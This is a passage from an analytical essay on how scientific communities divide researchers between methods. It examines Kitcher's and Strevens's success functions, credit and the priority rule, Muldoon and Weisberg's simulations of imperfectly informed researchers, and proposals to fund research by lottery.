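The form of the returns curve matters a good deal for Kitcher's argument. Suppose the hundred chemists have ten years, the two methods again have ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, at most one of them can work, and a method that can work has a threshold between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, as before. By Suppes's reasoning, the planner divides the chemists in proportion to the ceilings, 67 to 33, which gives a 0.517 chance of success. The credit equilibrium is 72 to 28, which gives 0.516, while leaving everyone on crystallography gives 0.400. Credit therefore achieves almost all of the possible gain over leaving everyone on crystallography, whereas with Kitcher's first curve and k = 0.02 it achieved about half. Both curves have diminishing returns, so that property alone does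 not determine how well credit works.

A mistaken ceiling also does less harm here. If everyone believes that model building's ceiling is 0.15, the prize-seekers divide 88 to 12 and their true chance falls to 0.497. With k = 0.02, the same error made them abandon model building. But the prize-seekers still cannot reach the good division if they all start on crystallography and move one at a time, because a lone model builder would contribute only 10 researcher-years, too few for any chance of success.

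### Critical mass, shared tools and crowding

A method may also have a critical mass because researchers help one another. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, model a research group's strength as the sum of what its members can do alone and what they gain from working in pairs. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so its strength grows faster than its size. Past a certain size, people can't communicate effectively with everyone, so the group divides into subgroups and each new member adds roughly the same amount.

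For example, if each person contributes 1 unit of strength, each pair contributes 0.2 and the breakpoint is 12 people, the first member adds 1 unit and the twelfth adds 3.2. Beyond the breakpoint, a newcomer adds about 2.1 units, the group's average strength per member. Kenna and Berche define critical mass as the size at which a small group starts to benefit more from a newcomer than a large group would. In their model this is half the breakpoint, or about six people here.

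Strength in this sense measures research quality, not the probability of success. But if strength replaces the number of researchers in the duplication formula, and the problem is hard enough that one person has little chance alone, the result is an S-shaped curve like Kitcher's second. Duplication reduces what each newcomer adds, but at first the gain from new pairs outweighs this loss.

Shared tools can have a similar effect. If one telescope can serve a whole community, the first users pay for it and later users don't have to. *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour* (De Langhe and Greiff 2010) compares science to the software industry, where a widely used operating system attracts more programs and therefore more users. Scientists who share techniques and standards can reuse one another's results with almost no effort, and switching to another approach means learning new skills.

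De Langhe and Greiff accept that scientists within one such cluster compete for a prize, as Kitcher describes, and that returns may diminish there. But they argue that the size of the prize depends on how many people consider the problem important. This changes the reward for success, not the chance of success. In the six-chemist example, suppose the prize for each method is proportional to the number of people using it. Each chemist's share is then the same however many join, so the expected reward depends only on the method's chance of success, which is 0.59 with six crystallographers and 0.12 with a lone model builder. None of the six crystallographers would gain by switching, even though both methods have diminishing returns. Credit can therefore fail to divide a community between methods even when the success functions have the shape that Kitcher and Strevens want.

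Stich's example of biologists disturbing the animals they observe raises the opposite problem. An additional observer's marginal contribution eventually becomes negative, which is an extreme form of diminishing returns. Suppose n observers have a 0.1n − 0.005n² chance of success. The chance peaks at 0.5 with ten observers, when each can expect 0.05 in credit. If other work offers only 0.022, more people will join until there are 15 observers and the chance of success has fallen to 0.375. Under Marge the fifteenth would leave, because her presence lowers the group's chance by 0.045.

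### Collaborators in a race

In all these examples, a method's chance of success depends on how many people use it. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2015) argue in *Scientific Collaboration* that it can depend just as much on how those people organize themselves. In their model, researchers compete to complete a series of steps and can publish only the last one. Each researcher has a fixed chance of passing the current step in each period. Collaborators tell one another whenever they pass a step, so the whole group moves on together. The first group to finish gets the reward, and its members share it equally.

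Collaboration brings no benefit beyond this sharing. If each researcher has a 0.5 chance of passing a step, a group of k passes it with probability 1 − 0.5^k, which is the duplication formula. A group of four has a 0.938 chance per period and a group of five has 0.969, an advantage of about 3 percent. Yet when two such groups race through ten steps, the larger one earns 57 percent more reward per unit of time, because only the first group to finish is rewarded and a small advantage at every step makes the larger group considerably more likely to finish first.

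With three researchers, this can produce increasing returns. Working separately, each earns 0.417 per unit of time. If two collaborate, they earn 1.440 between them, and the third earns 0.107. If all three collaborate, they earn 1.770 between them. The second member therefore adds 1.023 to the group's earnings, more than twice what one researcher earned alone, while the third adds only 0.330. About two thirds of the pair's gain comes at the expense of the third researcher, and the rest comes from finishing sooner. Once the third joins, the group has no competitor left to take rewards from.

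Increasing returns of this kind are mostly private. They give researchers a reason to join a growing group, but the community benefits only from the faster progress. A planner who judged a method by the credit its groups earn would overestimate what additional researchers contribute.

How well a community does depends on how its researchers are organized as well as how many there are, and this is the more serious difficulty for Kitcher's approach. Ten researchers earn 1.998 per unit of time if they all collaborate but 1.442 if they all work alone, which is less than the 1.536 earned by two collaborators. A table with one success probability for ten researchers would have to specify how they were organized. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert do not conclude that such tables are always illegitimate, since Kitcher and Strevens were studying the choice between methods, not collaboration within one. But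 anyone who wanted to estimate a real success function would need to know how the researchers were organized.

A critical mass can also arise because a problem has several steps. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert measure reward per unit of time, which has diminishing returns in a fully collaborative community, but the chance of finishing by a deadline can have increasing returns at first. Suppose a problem has ten steps, each of which would take a lone researcher a year on average, and that collaborators work at constant rates and share every step. Five collaborators have a 0.03 chance of finishing within one year, ten have 0.54, fifteen have 0.93 and twenty have 0.995. If the problem had only one step, a single researcher would have a 0.63 chance and each additional researcher would add less, as in Kitcher's first curve.

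## What a method's probability of success means, and who could know it

Kitcher's and Strevens's formulas divide researchers in the same way whatever kind of probability they use, but whether researchers could know the probabilities depends a good deal on the kind. A chemist can look up how often crystallography has worked before, but not a probability that is a hidden property of a project nobody has tried.

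### Bets, frequencies and intrinsic chances

Muldoon and Weisberg reject the reading of a success probability as a frequency, the proportion of attempts that succeed, because the projects are presumably new and scientists will work on each only once.

The probability of success might instead be an intrinsic chance, a fact about the project itself. Muldoon and Weisberg think Kitcher and Strevens mostly have this in mind, since Strevens often refers to a program's "intrinsic potential", but they doubt that it makes sense. They argue that if many communities tried the same project, all would succeed if its assumptions were good and all would fail if they were faulty, so a ceiling of 0.25 on its probability of success could not mean that a quarter of them would succeed. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, had no chance of discovering how chemicals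 react. Researchers who thought that DNA carried heredity were right, so their chance of success was one, even though many colleagues were sceptical.

Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that success probabilities are subjective, and describe them as the bets a scientific community is willing to take. But researchers can bet differently, and the more of them there are, the less likely they are all to start with the same probabilities. Muldoon and Weisberg see nothing that would coordinate them, and doubt that evidence often brings their probabilities together later. In a scientific revolution, the ideas are too new to have a relevant record. In ordinary research, everyone may agree, based on past successes and failures, that one project is more promising than another, but still disagree about the probabilities.

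### Methods with a track record

The argument against frequencies is about projects, but Kitcher's chemists choose between methods. Although nobody has found the structure of their molecule before, chemists may have used crystallography on hundreds of others.

In a footnote, Kitcher defines a success function as the chance that a method will give a correct answer with n workers, if the world is as the community's current knowledge represents it. Suppose chemists choosing between crystallography and another method know little about their molecule, but similar numbers of people have tried both methods on a large class of earlier molecules. If crystallography succeeded much more often at every staffing level, it has the higher success function. Muldoon and Weisberg cite this footnote, but only for Kitcher's remark that any of the usual interpretations of probability would do.

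Baptiste Bedessem (2018), in *The division of cognitive labor: two missing dimensions of the debate*, complains that modellers in this field treat methods, theories, approaches and research programs as interchangeable. The distinction between methods and theories affects what a probability of success can mean. Crystallography has a track record, but the theory that DNA carries heredity was either right or wrong, and there is no obvious class of similar theories whose successes we could count.

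*A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), an economics paper, also makes a researcher's probability of success depend on existing knowledge, along with the question she chooses and how intensively she searches for the answer. Its model can calculate this probability because it assumes a particular mathematical relationship between the answers to different questions. Real chemists would have to work out for themselves how well findings about one molecule predict findings about another.

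Two chemists might well disagree about a method's probability of success even if both use its record correctly. If crystallography has revealed 30 of 100 earlier structures, one might put its chance of revealing a new molecule's structure at 0.30. The other might count only the 20 earlier molecules most like the new one, find that crystallography worked on two of them, and say 0.10.

Even an agreed record may not determine the success function. Suppose ten crystallographers worked on each of the 100 attempts, and 30 attempts succeeded. This record fits a ceiling of 0.35 that ten people nearly reach, but it fits equally well a ceiling of 0.9 that the method approaches slowly. Fifty people would have about a 0.35 chance of success in the first case and a 0.78 chance in the second. Attempts with different numbers of people would help to tell the two apart. Kitcher's footnote therefore answers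 the claim that success probabilities cannot be frequencies, but it does less to answer the claim that past research gives only qualitative guidance. Kitcher infers only a ranking from his imagined record.

### Sound methods can still fail

Muldoon and Weisberg's argument against intrinsic chances applies better to the ceiling, which is a method's chance of success with unlimited effort, than to the rest of the success function. A method with good assumptions can still fail when people and time are limited. If such a method has a ceiling of 1 and k = 0.1 in Kitcher's first formula, five chemists have a 0.39 chance of success and twenty have a 0.86 chance.

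Kitcher makes this distinction explicitly when he turns from methods to rival theories. The chance that a theory overcomes its current problems is then

q × p*(n)

where q is the probability that the theory is true and p*(n) is the probability that a true theory overcomes its problems when n people work on it. Muldoon and Weisberg's argument would set q to one or zero. It would leave p*(n) anywhere in between.

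People give heads a probability of one half, even if the result of the toss is already determined, because they don't know the details that decide how the coin lands. A method's probability of success can be understood the same way. It can lie between zero and one even if, as a determinist could object, the outcome was already certain for these twenty people in this particular year.

The zero-or-one reading would also remove the problem that Kitcher set out to solve. In his fable, only model building could have revealed the structure. On that reading, crystallography's ceiling would be zero, and a planner who knew this would send everyone to build models, with no reason to divide them between the two methods. Yet Kitcher gives crystallography the higher success function, and he can only mean higher given what the chemists know. His phrase for the ceiling, the "intrinsic prospects" of a method,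 obscures this dependence on their knowledge.

### Evidence and agreement

This suggests a reading that Muldoon and Weisberg do not list separately: a method's success probability is how strongly the community's evidence supports the prediction that it will work. Unlike a bet, this is something a researcher can get wrong, for example by overlooking half the record. People who share their evidence also have a reason to agree, so shared evidence could coordinate their estimates. How well it does so depends on how much evidence they have.

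Suppose two chemists want to estimate the ceiling of model building, which is its probability of success when it has all the people it can use. They have records of earlier molecules on which the method was staffed at that level. One chemist starts as if she had already seen the method succeed on four molecules out of ten, and the other starts as if it had succeeded on one out of ten. The true success rate is 30 percent.

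| Earlier molecules on record | First chemist's estimate | Second chemist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the earlier example with a hundred chemists and k = 0.02, being the first model builder was worthwhile only for a chemist who put the ceiling above 0.262. The second chemist would refuse to go first with ten molecules on record, but both would be willing with a hundred molecules. Even if their estimates differ, the two chemists will make the same choice as long as both estimates are on the same side of 0.262.

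Muldoon and Weisberg's doubt is therefore strongest for new methods, which have few or no comparable cases. It is weaker for an established technique applied to another problem of a familiar type. For threshold problems, where the success function describes people's beliefs about difficulty, the question is how far they share those beliefs.

### Kitcher's defence

Kitcher and Strevens both state a version of the requirement that everyone know the success functions, although Muldoon and Weisberg also say that neither explicitly discusses it. Kitcher raises the objection himself, asking whether it is "highly unrealistic" to suppose that each scientist has enough information about the probabilities. He also lists "universal recognition of the right probabilities" among the idealizations in his model of theory choice. Strevens's version, which Shaw quotes, applies only to the central planner.

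He again answers that philosophers who study evidence also put numbers on everyday judgments. But much of their work needs only one number per theory, while a model of allocation needs a success function, which gives a different probability of success for every possible size of the workforce, and nobody has ever seen most of those sizes.

A rough ranking of the methods is not enough to determine the best division of chemists. In the table for six chemists, crystallography has the better chance at every staffing level, and the best division is four crystallographers and two model builders. If two model builders had a 0.15 chance of success instead of 0.20, crystallography would still rank first at every level. But the second model builder would add only 0.03, less than the 0.05 she would add as the fifth crystallographer, so the best division would be five and one.

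Some of the judgments that Kitcher mentions are more useful than a ranking. Someone who thinks a method is overrepresented may mean that the last person to join it would do more good working on another method. If returns diminish, that judgment is enough for a planner to move one person in the right direction, but not for a chemist to work out which method offers her the larger expected share of a prize.

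Under Marge, she needs to know her own marginal contribution, and a track record is a poor way to find it. With k = 0.02, the 67th crystallographer added about 0.003 to the probability of success. To distinguish that from zero by comparing success rates, chemists would need records of roughly 200,000 molecules with 66 crystallographers on each, and as many again with 67. They would need far fewer if they assumed a formula for the curve, but much of the answer would then come from the formula.

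Asking researchers for numbers would not solve this. *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013) points out that people in psychology experiments will readily give a probability for almost anything, but the number may have little to do with what they thought beforehand, and a different procedure would produce a different number. A chemist who thinks that model building is "worth a try" might report a ceiling of 0.25 or 0.30, depending on how someone asked. In the example with k = 0.02, that difference determines whether anyone builds models.

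Kitcher has another possible defence. He considers the suggestion that a theory's support should be a range instead of a single number, and replies that one can easily construct cases in which the community would still want a minority to pursue the less favored theory. This reply also works for methods, up to a point. Suppose crystallography's ceiling is 0.6, k is 0.02 for both methods, and everyone knows only that model building's ceiling is between 0.2 and 0.35. The best number of model builders is 23 if that ceiling is 0.2 and 37 if it is 0.35, so the community should certainly divide. But prize-seekers would supply no model builders if they all believed the ceiling was 0.2, and only 18 if they all believed it was 0.35. Rough knowledge is therefore enough to establish that the community should divide, but not that competition for credit will make it do so.

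### Strevens's defence

Strevens replies that ignorance of the programs' potentials is an obstacle for every scheme. He is right that it hinders every scheme in reaching the best allocation, but it can harm some schemes more than others. In the example of the hundred chemists, when the estimate of model building's ceiling was halved, the planner misplaced far fewer people than the prize-seekers did. Assigning chemists by coin toss required no knowledge of the ceilings.

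Strevens wants to explain why science has the priority rule, so he does not need the rule to reach the optimum. It would be enough if the rule did better than realistic alternatives among people who know about as much as real scientists do. That is a claim about how large the losses are, and the fact that the obstacle is universal doesn't help to establish it. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens 2013) also looks at how the rule could go wrong. It considers several possible causes of herding, in which one research program ends up with far more people than it should have.

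### Predicting the content of future research

Shaw draws a broader objection from Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher best known for denying that science has a universal method. Shaw argues that models of research allocation assume we can predict the content of future research with reasonable accuracy. He calls this assumption the projection postulate and finds it in the work of Kitcher and Strevens and in a separate model by Weisberg and Muldoon. His example is research on blackbody radiation, the radiation that an ideal absorber gives off when heated. This was research on quantum mechanics in 1910 and is now also research on the greenhouse effect, but a funder in 1910 who wanted to learn about climate change would have had no reason to support it.

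One of Shaw's arguments draws on theories that were abandoned and later revived. Ptolemy called the motion of the earth entirely ridiculous. Atomism looked like a failing program in the late 1800s, when Ludwig Boltzmann was still defending it, but it led to one of the great discoveries of twentieth-century physics. Feyerabend finds such revivals unsurprising, because nobody ever explores an idea completely and people learn its value only by pursuing it.

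Any forecast of a theory's value therefore needs a date. Suppose funders expect theory A to produce more than theory B within ten years. B might produce much more than A within fifty, but they can't assign that a probability if fifty years is too far ahead to predict. Shaw concludes that their forecast justifies choosing A only if they urgently need results within ten years. He grants that some research is urgent, but denies that all of it is, because practical knowledge often depends on discoveries made for unrelated reasons. Our knowledge of mental illness, for instance, depends on Coulomb's law of electric force.

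Shaw is right that the date matters, and the best division of Kitcher's chemists also depended on their deadline. But his conclusion is too strong. If funders know nothing about how A and B will compare in fifty years, they have no long-term reason to prefer B, and A's advantage over the next ten years is still a reason to prefer A. Shaw answers that they will have chosen badly if B turns out to be worth more. That judges the choice by information nobody had when it was made. Dellsén argues in *Promoting Scientific Progress* that promoting progress means, roughly, raising the expected amount of it, and a choice can do that and still turn out badly. The revivals do support keeping a few people on B so that the field doesn't lose it altogether, but Kitcher had already concluded this from the history of continental drift, as Shaw partly recognizes.

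Shaw also argues that attempts to justify the projection postulate are circular. Funders might appeal to an accepted scientific method, to experts or to background knowledge. Any of these could be mistaken, and Feyerabend holds that scientists find such mistakes mainly by developing rivals to what they already accept. If funders use the accepted view to decide which rivals deserve money, they may prevent the work that would have exposed its faults. Shaw accepts that this argument has less force in what Thomas Kuhn called normal science, where researchers share a framework and work out its details. This concession matters a lot for Kitcher's case, because his chemists, unlike the geologists who argued about continental drift, agree about the question, the methods and what would count as an answer.

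The best reply to Shaw is that one can predict a method's success without predicting what it will find. Chemists who know that crystallography has revealed 30 of 100 similar structures have some idea of its chances with the next one, without knowing what that structure will be. Shaw himself accepts a kind of estimate much like a success function. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Peirce, he argues that funders can estimate in advance how the returns to a research program will decline, and can therefore judge its risk without predicting its findings.

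The reply doesn't cover the blackbody case. Nobody in 1910 could have estimated how likely that research was to help with climate change, because the question did not yet exist in its present form. Even perfect success functions for every method on the list would not give the probability of achieving a goal that is not on it.

### Funding by lottery

Shaw tentatively proposes a lottery instead. Reviewers would reject crank proposals, and every other new proposal would have an equal chance of funding. Established programs would have separate grants, because their prospects are easier to judge and they need steady support. Barbara Goodwin had objected that any cut-off will misplace some proposals close to it, and that repeating this argument would eventually put every proposal into the lottery. Shaw replies that the grey area between crank proposals and the rest is small.

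Some funders already use lotteries. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018) reviews schemes with a random element, including the Explorer Grants that New Zealand's Health Research Council began in 2013 and a Volkswagen Foundation program that changed its rules in 2017. *Funding Science by Lottery* (2015) argues that random choice can counteract peer reviewers' bias towards the familiar, since the effects of a research project change over time. Bedessem reports that in Avin's simulations, a lottery could produce the most significant research overall, depending on the size of the field. *Peer Review, Innovation, and Predicting the Future of Science* argues that even advocates of lotteries trust peer review too much, and so restrict the use of lotteries too tightly.

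However, a lottery still requires judgments of promise. *Peer review in funding-by-lottery* (Shaw 2023) notes that such schemes still use peer review. Rejecting a crank's proposal means judging that it has almost no chance of success, and respectable proposals with poor prospects are harder cases. A method with a ceiling of 0.05 is not a crank's method, but when model building had that ceiling, assigning chemists by coin toss did worse than leaving them all on crystallography.

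Funders could try to avoid such losses by comparing expected benefits, costs and risks. *Rationally warranted promise* likens this approach to health economics, where planners must divide limited money among programs with uncertain results. This approach is worthwhile only if people can forecast somewhat better than chance. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* concludes that peer reviewers can, though far from perfectly.

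A lottery among proposals also lets applicants' choices determine how grants are divided between methods. If 90 of 100 acceptable proposals use crystallography and 10 use model building, about 45 of 50 grants will go to crystallography and about five to model building. When researchers have crowded into one method, the draw will on average reproduce the crowding. To correct it, the funder would have to sort the proposals by method and decide how many grants each method should get.

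## Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations of researchers with imperfect knowledge

In 2011, Muldoon and Weisberg used computer simulations to test whether credit can still divide researchers well enough among projects when they don't know the true success functions. They used the same simulations to test what happens when researchers don't know what all their colleagues are doing.

Muldoon and Weisberg could not model differences in what researchers know by adjusting the earlier formulas. Kitcher and Strevens calculate what one researcher would do and let that researcher represent all the others, so everyone in their models has the same information. In a simulation, each researcher can know something different.

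### The simulated community

In most of the tests, 500 simulated researchers, or agents, choose between two projects. The program places them at random on a 35 by 35 torus, a square whose opposite edges join. Distance represents how readily two researchers communicate, not how far apart they work. Each agent sees the choices of colleagues within its radius of vision. No two agents are more than about 24 units apart, so with a radius of that size, each agent sees every other agent's choice.

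Each project has the success function

P(N) = K/(1 + e^(−rN))

where N is the number of agents on the project, K is its ceiling and r is its responsiveness. Muldoon and Weisberg call r "easiness". The project with the higher r is the easier one, because it needs fewer people to come close to its ceiling.

The agents are rewarded under Marge, so each one multiplies the amount it would add to each project's chance of success by that project's payoff, and picks the project with the higher result. They start on random projects and choose one at a time in random order. An early choice may look wrong once others have moved, so the program repeats this round of choices ten times to let the agents settle. Kitcher and Strevens don't face this problem because they consider only the last person to choose.

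Before relaxing any idealizations, Muldoon and Weisberg checked that fully informed agents behave as Strevens describes. When there were few agents, all of them chose the easier project. With more agents, a minority chose the harder one, and with more still, a majority did. The match is only qualitative because Strevens gives no numbers to compare.

If the ceilings are equal and r is 0.02 for the harder project and 0.03 for the easier one, the formula implies that everyone should work on the easier project in a community of up to about 44 people. Once there are more than about 125, the majority should work on the harder project. With 500, the optimal allocation is 292 on the harder project and 208 on the easier one, because 208 are enough to bring the easier project very close to its ceiling.

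### Agents who see only some of their colleagues

Muldoon and Weisberg read the distribution assumption as a claim about a single research domain, since nobody could know what every scientist in the world is working on. They still doubt it, because most domains have too many people and programs, spread over too many places, for everyone to keep track. Scientists are more likely to know about work by their own laboratory, people nearby and people they already have some relationship with. Muldoon and Weisberg's criticism also applies to a 1999 model by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, which doesn't use success functions but still assumes that everyone knows how researchers are distributed.

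To test the assumption, Muldoon and Weisberg gave the two projects equal ceilings and payoffs and reduced the agents' radius of vision in steps from 24 units to one. As the radius shrank, agents moved from the harder project to the easier one. At 12 units or less, the easier project had most of the agents. Below 7 units, no agents worked on the harder project.

This happens because each agent counts only the colleagues within its radius. With 500 agents on the torus, a radius of 12 takes in about 185 colleagues and a radius of 7 about 63. An agent that sees 63 colleagues chooses as if the whole community had 64 members, and small communities should concentrate on the easier project. Reducing the radius therefore reverses the pattern that Muldoon and Weisberg found when they added agents, and the harder project goes from having a majority of the agents to having none.

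Muldoon and Weisberg do not give the values of r for this test. If the values are 0.02 and 0.03, which they use elsewhere, the majority should change when agents see about 125 colleagues, and the harder project should have no agents left when each sees about 44. Those numbers correspond to radii of about 10 and 6, not far from the 12 and 7 they report.

The same explanation accounts for their finding that the changes come at smaller radii when agents are more densely packed. With 1,000 agents on the torus, a radius of 7 would be enough to see 125 colleagues. Muldoon and Weisberg suggest that small samples are more representative in a dense population. But the agents don't treat what they see as a sample, so the number of colleagues they see matters more than how representative those colleagues are.

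Muldoon and Weisberg give two reasons why agents could not remedy this by treating their neighbours as a sample and scaling up. First, the sample would be biased, because people mostly talk to colleagues with similar interests. Second, researchers would need to know the actual number of people on each project, and nobody has a good way to find out how large a research community is, since membership lists and conference attendance are weak proxies.

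The second reason is less serious than it looks, at least for the 500 agents. Suppose they see the correct proportions but believe the community has only 250 members. With r at 0.02 and 0.03, the number who settle on the harder project would be 282 instead of 292. If they believed the community had 1,000 members, it would be 296. Conference attendance is surely a good enough guide to estimate the community's size to within a factor of two. In smaller communities the error can matter more. The best division of 80 agents puts 31 on the harder project, but if they all believed the community had only 40 members, nobody would work on it.

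The point about bias is harder to answer, and the simulations don't test it, because they place agents at random and so give every agent a fair sample. *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (2013), a later paper by Weisberg, suggests adding a network of communicating scientists to models like Kitcher's. The network could represent laboratories whose members mostly know one another. It isn't obvious whether biased samples would make the misallocation better or worse. Muldoon and Weisberg expect them to make it worse, but a crystallographer who mostly meets other crystallographers will overestimate how crowded crystallography is, which is a reason to leave it.

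### Agents who disagree about the success functions

In their other main test, Muldoon and Weisberg restored full vision and let agents' beliefs vary. Every agent knew the formula and the true ceilings, but each had its own values of r, drawn at random from bell curves centred on the true values. A larger variance means more disagreement. The table shows how many of the 500 agents ended up on the wrong project. In every case, too many agents ended up on the easier project.

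| Variance of beliefs about r | Standard deviation | Misallocated when the true values are 0.02 and 0.03 | Misallocated when they are 0.02 and 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | – |
| 0.000025 | 0.005 | 1% | Over 2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2.5% | Over 4% |
| 0.0004 | 0.02 | 7% | Nearly 12% |

With only 50 agents, the error was in the opposite direction. At the smallest variance, about 17 percent of them worked on the harder project when they should have worked on the easier one. Muldoon and Weisberg don't explain this reversal.

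Both results follow if disagreement moves a community towards an even split. At the optimal allocation, with 292 agents on the harder project and 208 on the easier one, one more agent would add almost the same to either project, so an agent with the true values of r is nearly indifferent. An agent with mistaken values usually has a clear preference, but the mistakes favour each project about equally often. Roughly 250 agents would therefore prefer each project, which is too few to keep 292 on the harder one.

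Some of these agents leave the harder project. As they do, another researcher would contribute more to it, so agents who only weakly preferred the other project return. The community settles where the number of agents who prefer the harder project equals the number working on it. If agents disagree more, fewer of them have weak preferences, so the community settles closer to an even split.

In a community of 50, the optimal allocation instead puts about 44 agents on the easier project and 6 on the harder one, so the tendency towards an even split moves agents onto the harder project.

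This explanation also fits the numbers. If each agent's beliefs about the two projects are independent, the settling points imply misallocations of about 1, 2.6 and 7 percent for true values of 0.02 and 0.03, and of just over 2, just over 4 and just under 12 percent for true values of 0.02 and 0.06. For 50 agents with true values of 0.02 and 0.03, the calculation gives about 15 percent, while the reported figure is 17 percent.

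When the community is large, an agent that overestimates a project's responsiveness, r, tends to avoid it, because the project seems to have nearly reached its ceiling. If 292 agents are on the harder project and someone believes that its r is 0.03 when it is actually 0.02, that agent's estimate of what one more person would add is about a twelfth of the true figure. In a small community, the same mistake makes the project more attractive.

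At the largest variance, some agents also hold absurd beliefs. When the true r is 0.02 and the standard deviation is also 0.02, about 16 percent of agents draw a negative value and so believe that every additional researcher makes the harder project less likely to succeed. About 7 percent believe this of the easier project. Muldoon and Weisberg do not say whether they removed such agents, but the calculation gives 7 percent misallocated only if they are included, and less than 5 percent if they are removed.

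### Both kinds of ignorance together

Muldoon and Weisberg then combined the two tests, using true values of 0.02 and 0.03, a variance of 0.0001 and a shrinking radius of vision. At radii between 24 and 9, the agents crowded onto the easier project more than they did with either kind of ignorance alone. As the radius shrank from 9 to 5, the allocation improved, although the agents had less information.

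Muldoon and Weisberg attribute the improvement to two errors that partly cancel. Agents that see few colleagues overestimate what they could add to the easier project. But when beliefs about r vary, some agents work on the harder project because they think it is easier than it is. Muldoon and Weisberg add that this is not an interesting reason for an allocation to improve.

The pull towards an even split explains why the change comes where it does. Agents need a radius of just under 10 to see more than about 125 colleagues. Those who see that many think their community should favour the harder project, so disagreement moves agents to the easier one and makes the error worse. At smaller radii, agents think their community should favour the easier project, and disagreement moves agents to the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg report the change at a radius of 9.

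The improvement can be large. At a radius of 5, an agent sees about 32 colleagues, and if every agent knew both values of r, they would all certainly choose the easier project. With a variance of 0.0001, a little over a quarter of the agents should choose the harder one. The community gets some of the benefit that Kitcher's hundred chemists got from tossing a coin, and for much the same reason. Random differences keep some people on a project that they would all abandon if they relied only on their shared information.

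### How much the misallocation costs

Muldoon and Weisberg measure misallocation by counting agents, and they describe even the smaller errors in the belief tests as considerable. They do not report how much the errors reduce the community's chance of success, but this can be calculated directly from the printed formula. They define social benefit by adding the projects' payoffs, so the natural measure is the sum of the two projects' chances of success. The next table gives this sum for 500 agents, equal ceilings, and r at 0.02 and 0.03.

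| On the harder project | On the easier project | Loss compared with the optimal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 292 | 208 | None |
| 257 | 243 | 0.08% |
| 250 | 250 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 400 | 6% |
| 0 | 500 | 25% |

The second row shows the result of the largest variance in beliefs, which misallocates 7 percent of the agents but lowers the summed chance by less than a tenth of one percent. When r is 0.06 for the easier project, misallocating 12 percent of the agents also lowers the summed chance by less than a tenth of one percent. Even splitting the agents equally lowers it very little, though Muldoon and Weisberg would call this misallocation severe because the majority is about to shift from one project to the other.

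There are two reasons for this. With 500 agents, both projects are close to their ceilings over a wide range of ways to divide them. And near any optimal allocation, one more agent would add almost the same to either project, so moving a few agents between projects makes little difference.

Deserting the harder project causes a much larger loss, but among the reported results only the distribution test produces it. The 25 percent in the last row is too low because the formula gives a project half its maximum chance of success when nobody works on it: when N is zero, e^(−rN) is 1 and P is K/2. Kitcher requires a success function to be zero when N is zero. Doubling the formula and subtracting K gives a function that meets this requirement and leads agents to the same choices under Marge. With that function, deserting the harder project halves the summed chance of success, while misallocating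 7 percent of the agents still reduces it by less than 0.2 percent.

The two tests therefore deserve different weight. Agents who see too few colleagues can do real damage to the community's chances of success, whereas agents who disagree about responsiveness in the way these simulations allow do very little harm.

### What the simulations leave out

That second result does not show that researchers can safely be ignorant of success functions, because the simulated agents are only mildly ignorant of them. Every agent knows the formula and the ceilings, and the agents' beliefs about r are correct on average. If they pooled their estimates, they would know r almost exactly, since even with the largest variance, the average of 500 independent draws would typically be wrong by less than 0.001.

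Real researchers have often read the same papers and may all make the same mistake. Pooling their estimates would not correct a shared mistake, which could do much more harm. The formula depends on r and N only through their product, so underestimating both projects' responsiveness by a factor of four has the same effect on choices as seeing only a quarter of one's colleagues. If all 500 agents could see the whole community but believed that the values were 0.005 and 0.0075 instead of 0.02 and 0.03, they would divide about evenly between the projects. If they all believed that both values were a twelfth of their true size, nobody would work on the harder project.

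Marge also makes the test less demanding, because its agents compare marginal contributions, as a planner does. A mistaken ceiling misplaced far fewer chemists when a planner assigned them than when they competed for equal shares of a prize. However, the printed formula could not sensibly test equal shares, because the first person to join an empty project would expect at least half its ceiling, with nobody to share it.

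The simulations also assume diminishing returns. Muldoon and Weisberg say that they follow Kitcher in using a logistic, or S-shaped, function, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this departs slightly from Strevens's requirement that returns diminish. They add that their conclusions also hold on the parts of the curve where returns do diminish. But the function they print is steepest at N = 0 and flattens as N increases. The curve is S-shaped only if it includes negative numbers of researchers, so each researcher who joins a project adds less than the one before.

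Muldoon and Weisberg appear to have simulated the formula they printed rather than an S-shaped curve like Kitcher's, which has increasing returns at first. They report that raising r from 0.03 to 0.06 means that the easier project needs almost 14 percent fewer agents. With the printed formula, the optimal number falls from 208 to 139, a difference of 13.8 percent of the 500 agents. Their tests therefore don't cover methods that need a critical mass, although Kitcher found that credit could fail for methods of this kind.

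### The claim about the priority rule

Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the priority rule brings the community closer to the optimal allocation than Marge does. Muldoon and Weisberg accept this for fully informed researchers but conclude that the rule makes matters worse when researchers are not fully informed. They report no simulations that use the priority rule, so this conclusion rests on argument.

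Muldoon and Weisberg also report, without figures, that when the projects are equally responsive but have different ceilings, agents with imperfect knowledge crowd onto the one with the higher ceiling. The priority rule also sends more people there than Marge does. Muldoon and Weisberg infer that the two effects would add up, perhaps until nobody worked on the other project.

A calculation with their formula supports the direction of this argument. Suppose r is 0.02 for both projects, the ceilings are 0.6 and 0.3, and the projects succeed or fail independently. Under Marge, agents desert the weaker project if they see fewer than about 88 colleagues. Under the priority rule, with credit shared as in Strevens's analysis, they desert it if they see fewer than about 104. The priority rule therefore makes desertion more likely than Marge does, though not by much.

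However, how many agents are too many depends on what a second success is worth. Muldoon and Weisberg assume that payoffs add up, and on that assumption a planner would assign 268 of the 500 agents in this example to the better project. Strevens defended the rule for cases in which a second success is nearly worthless, and a planner who saw no value in it would assign 282. Assigning the extra fourteen agents to the better project is therefore an error if payoffs add up but an improvement if a second success is worthless. Testing Strevens's claim would require simulations in which the second success adds nothing, and even then the agents' ignorance might outweigh the rule's advantage.

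### What a failure of robustness shows

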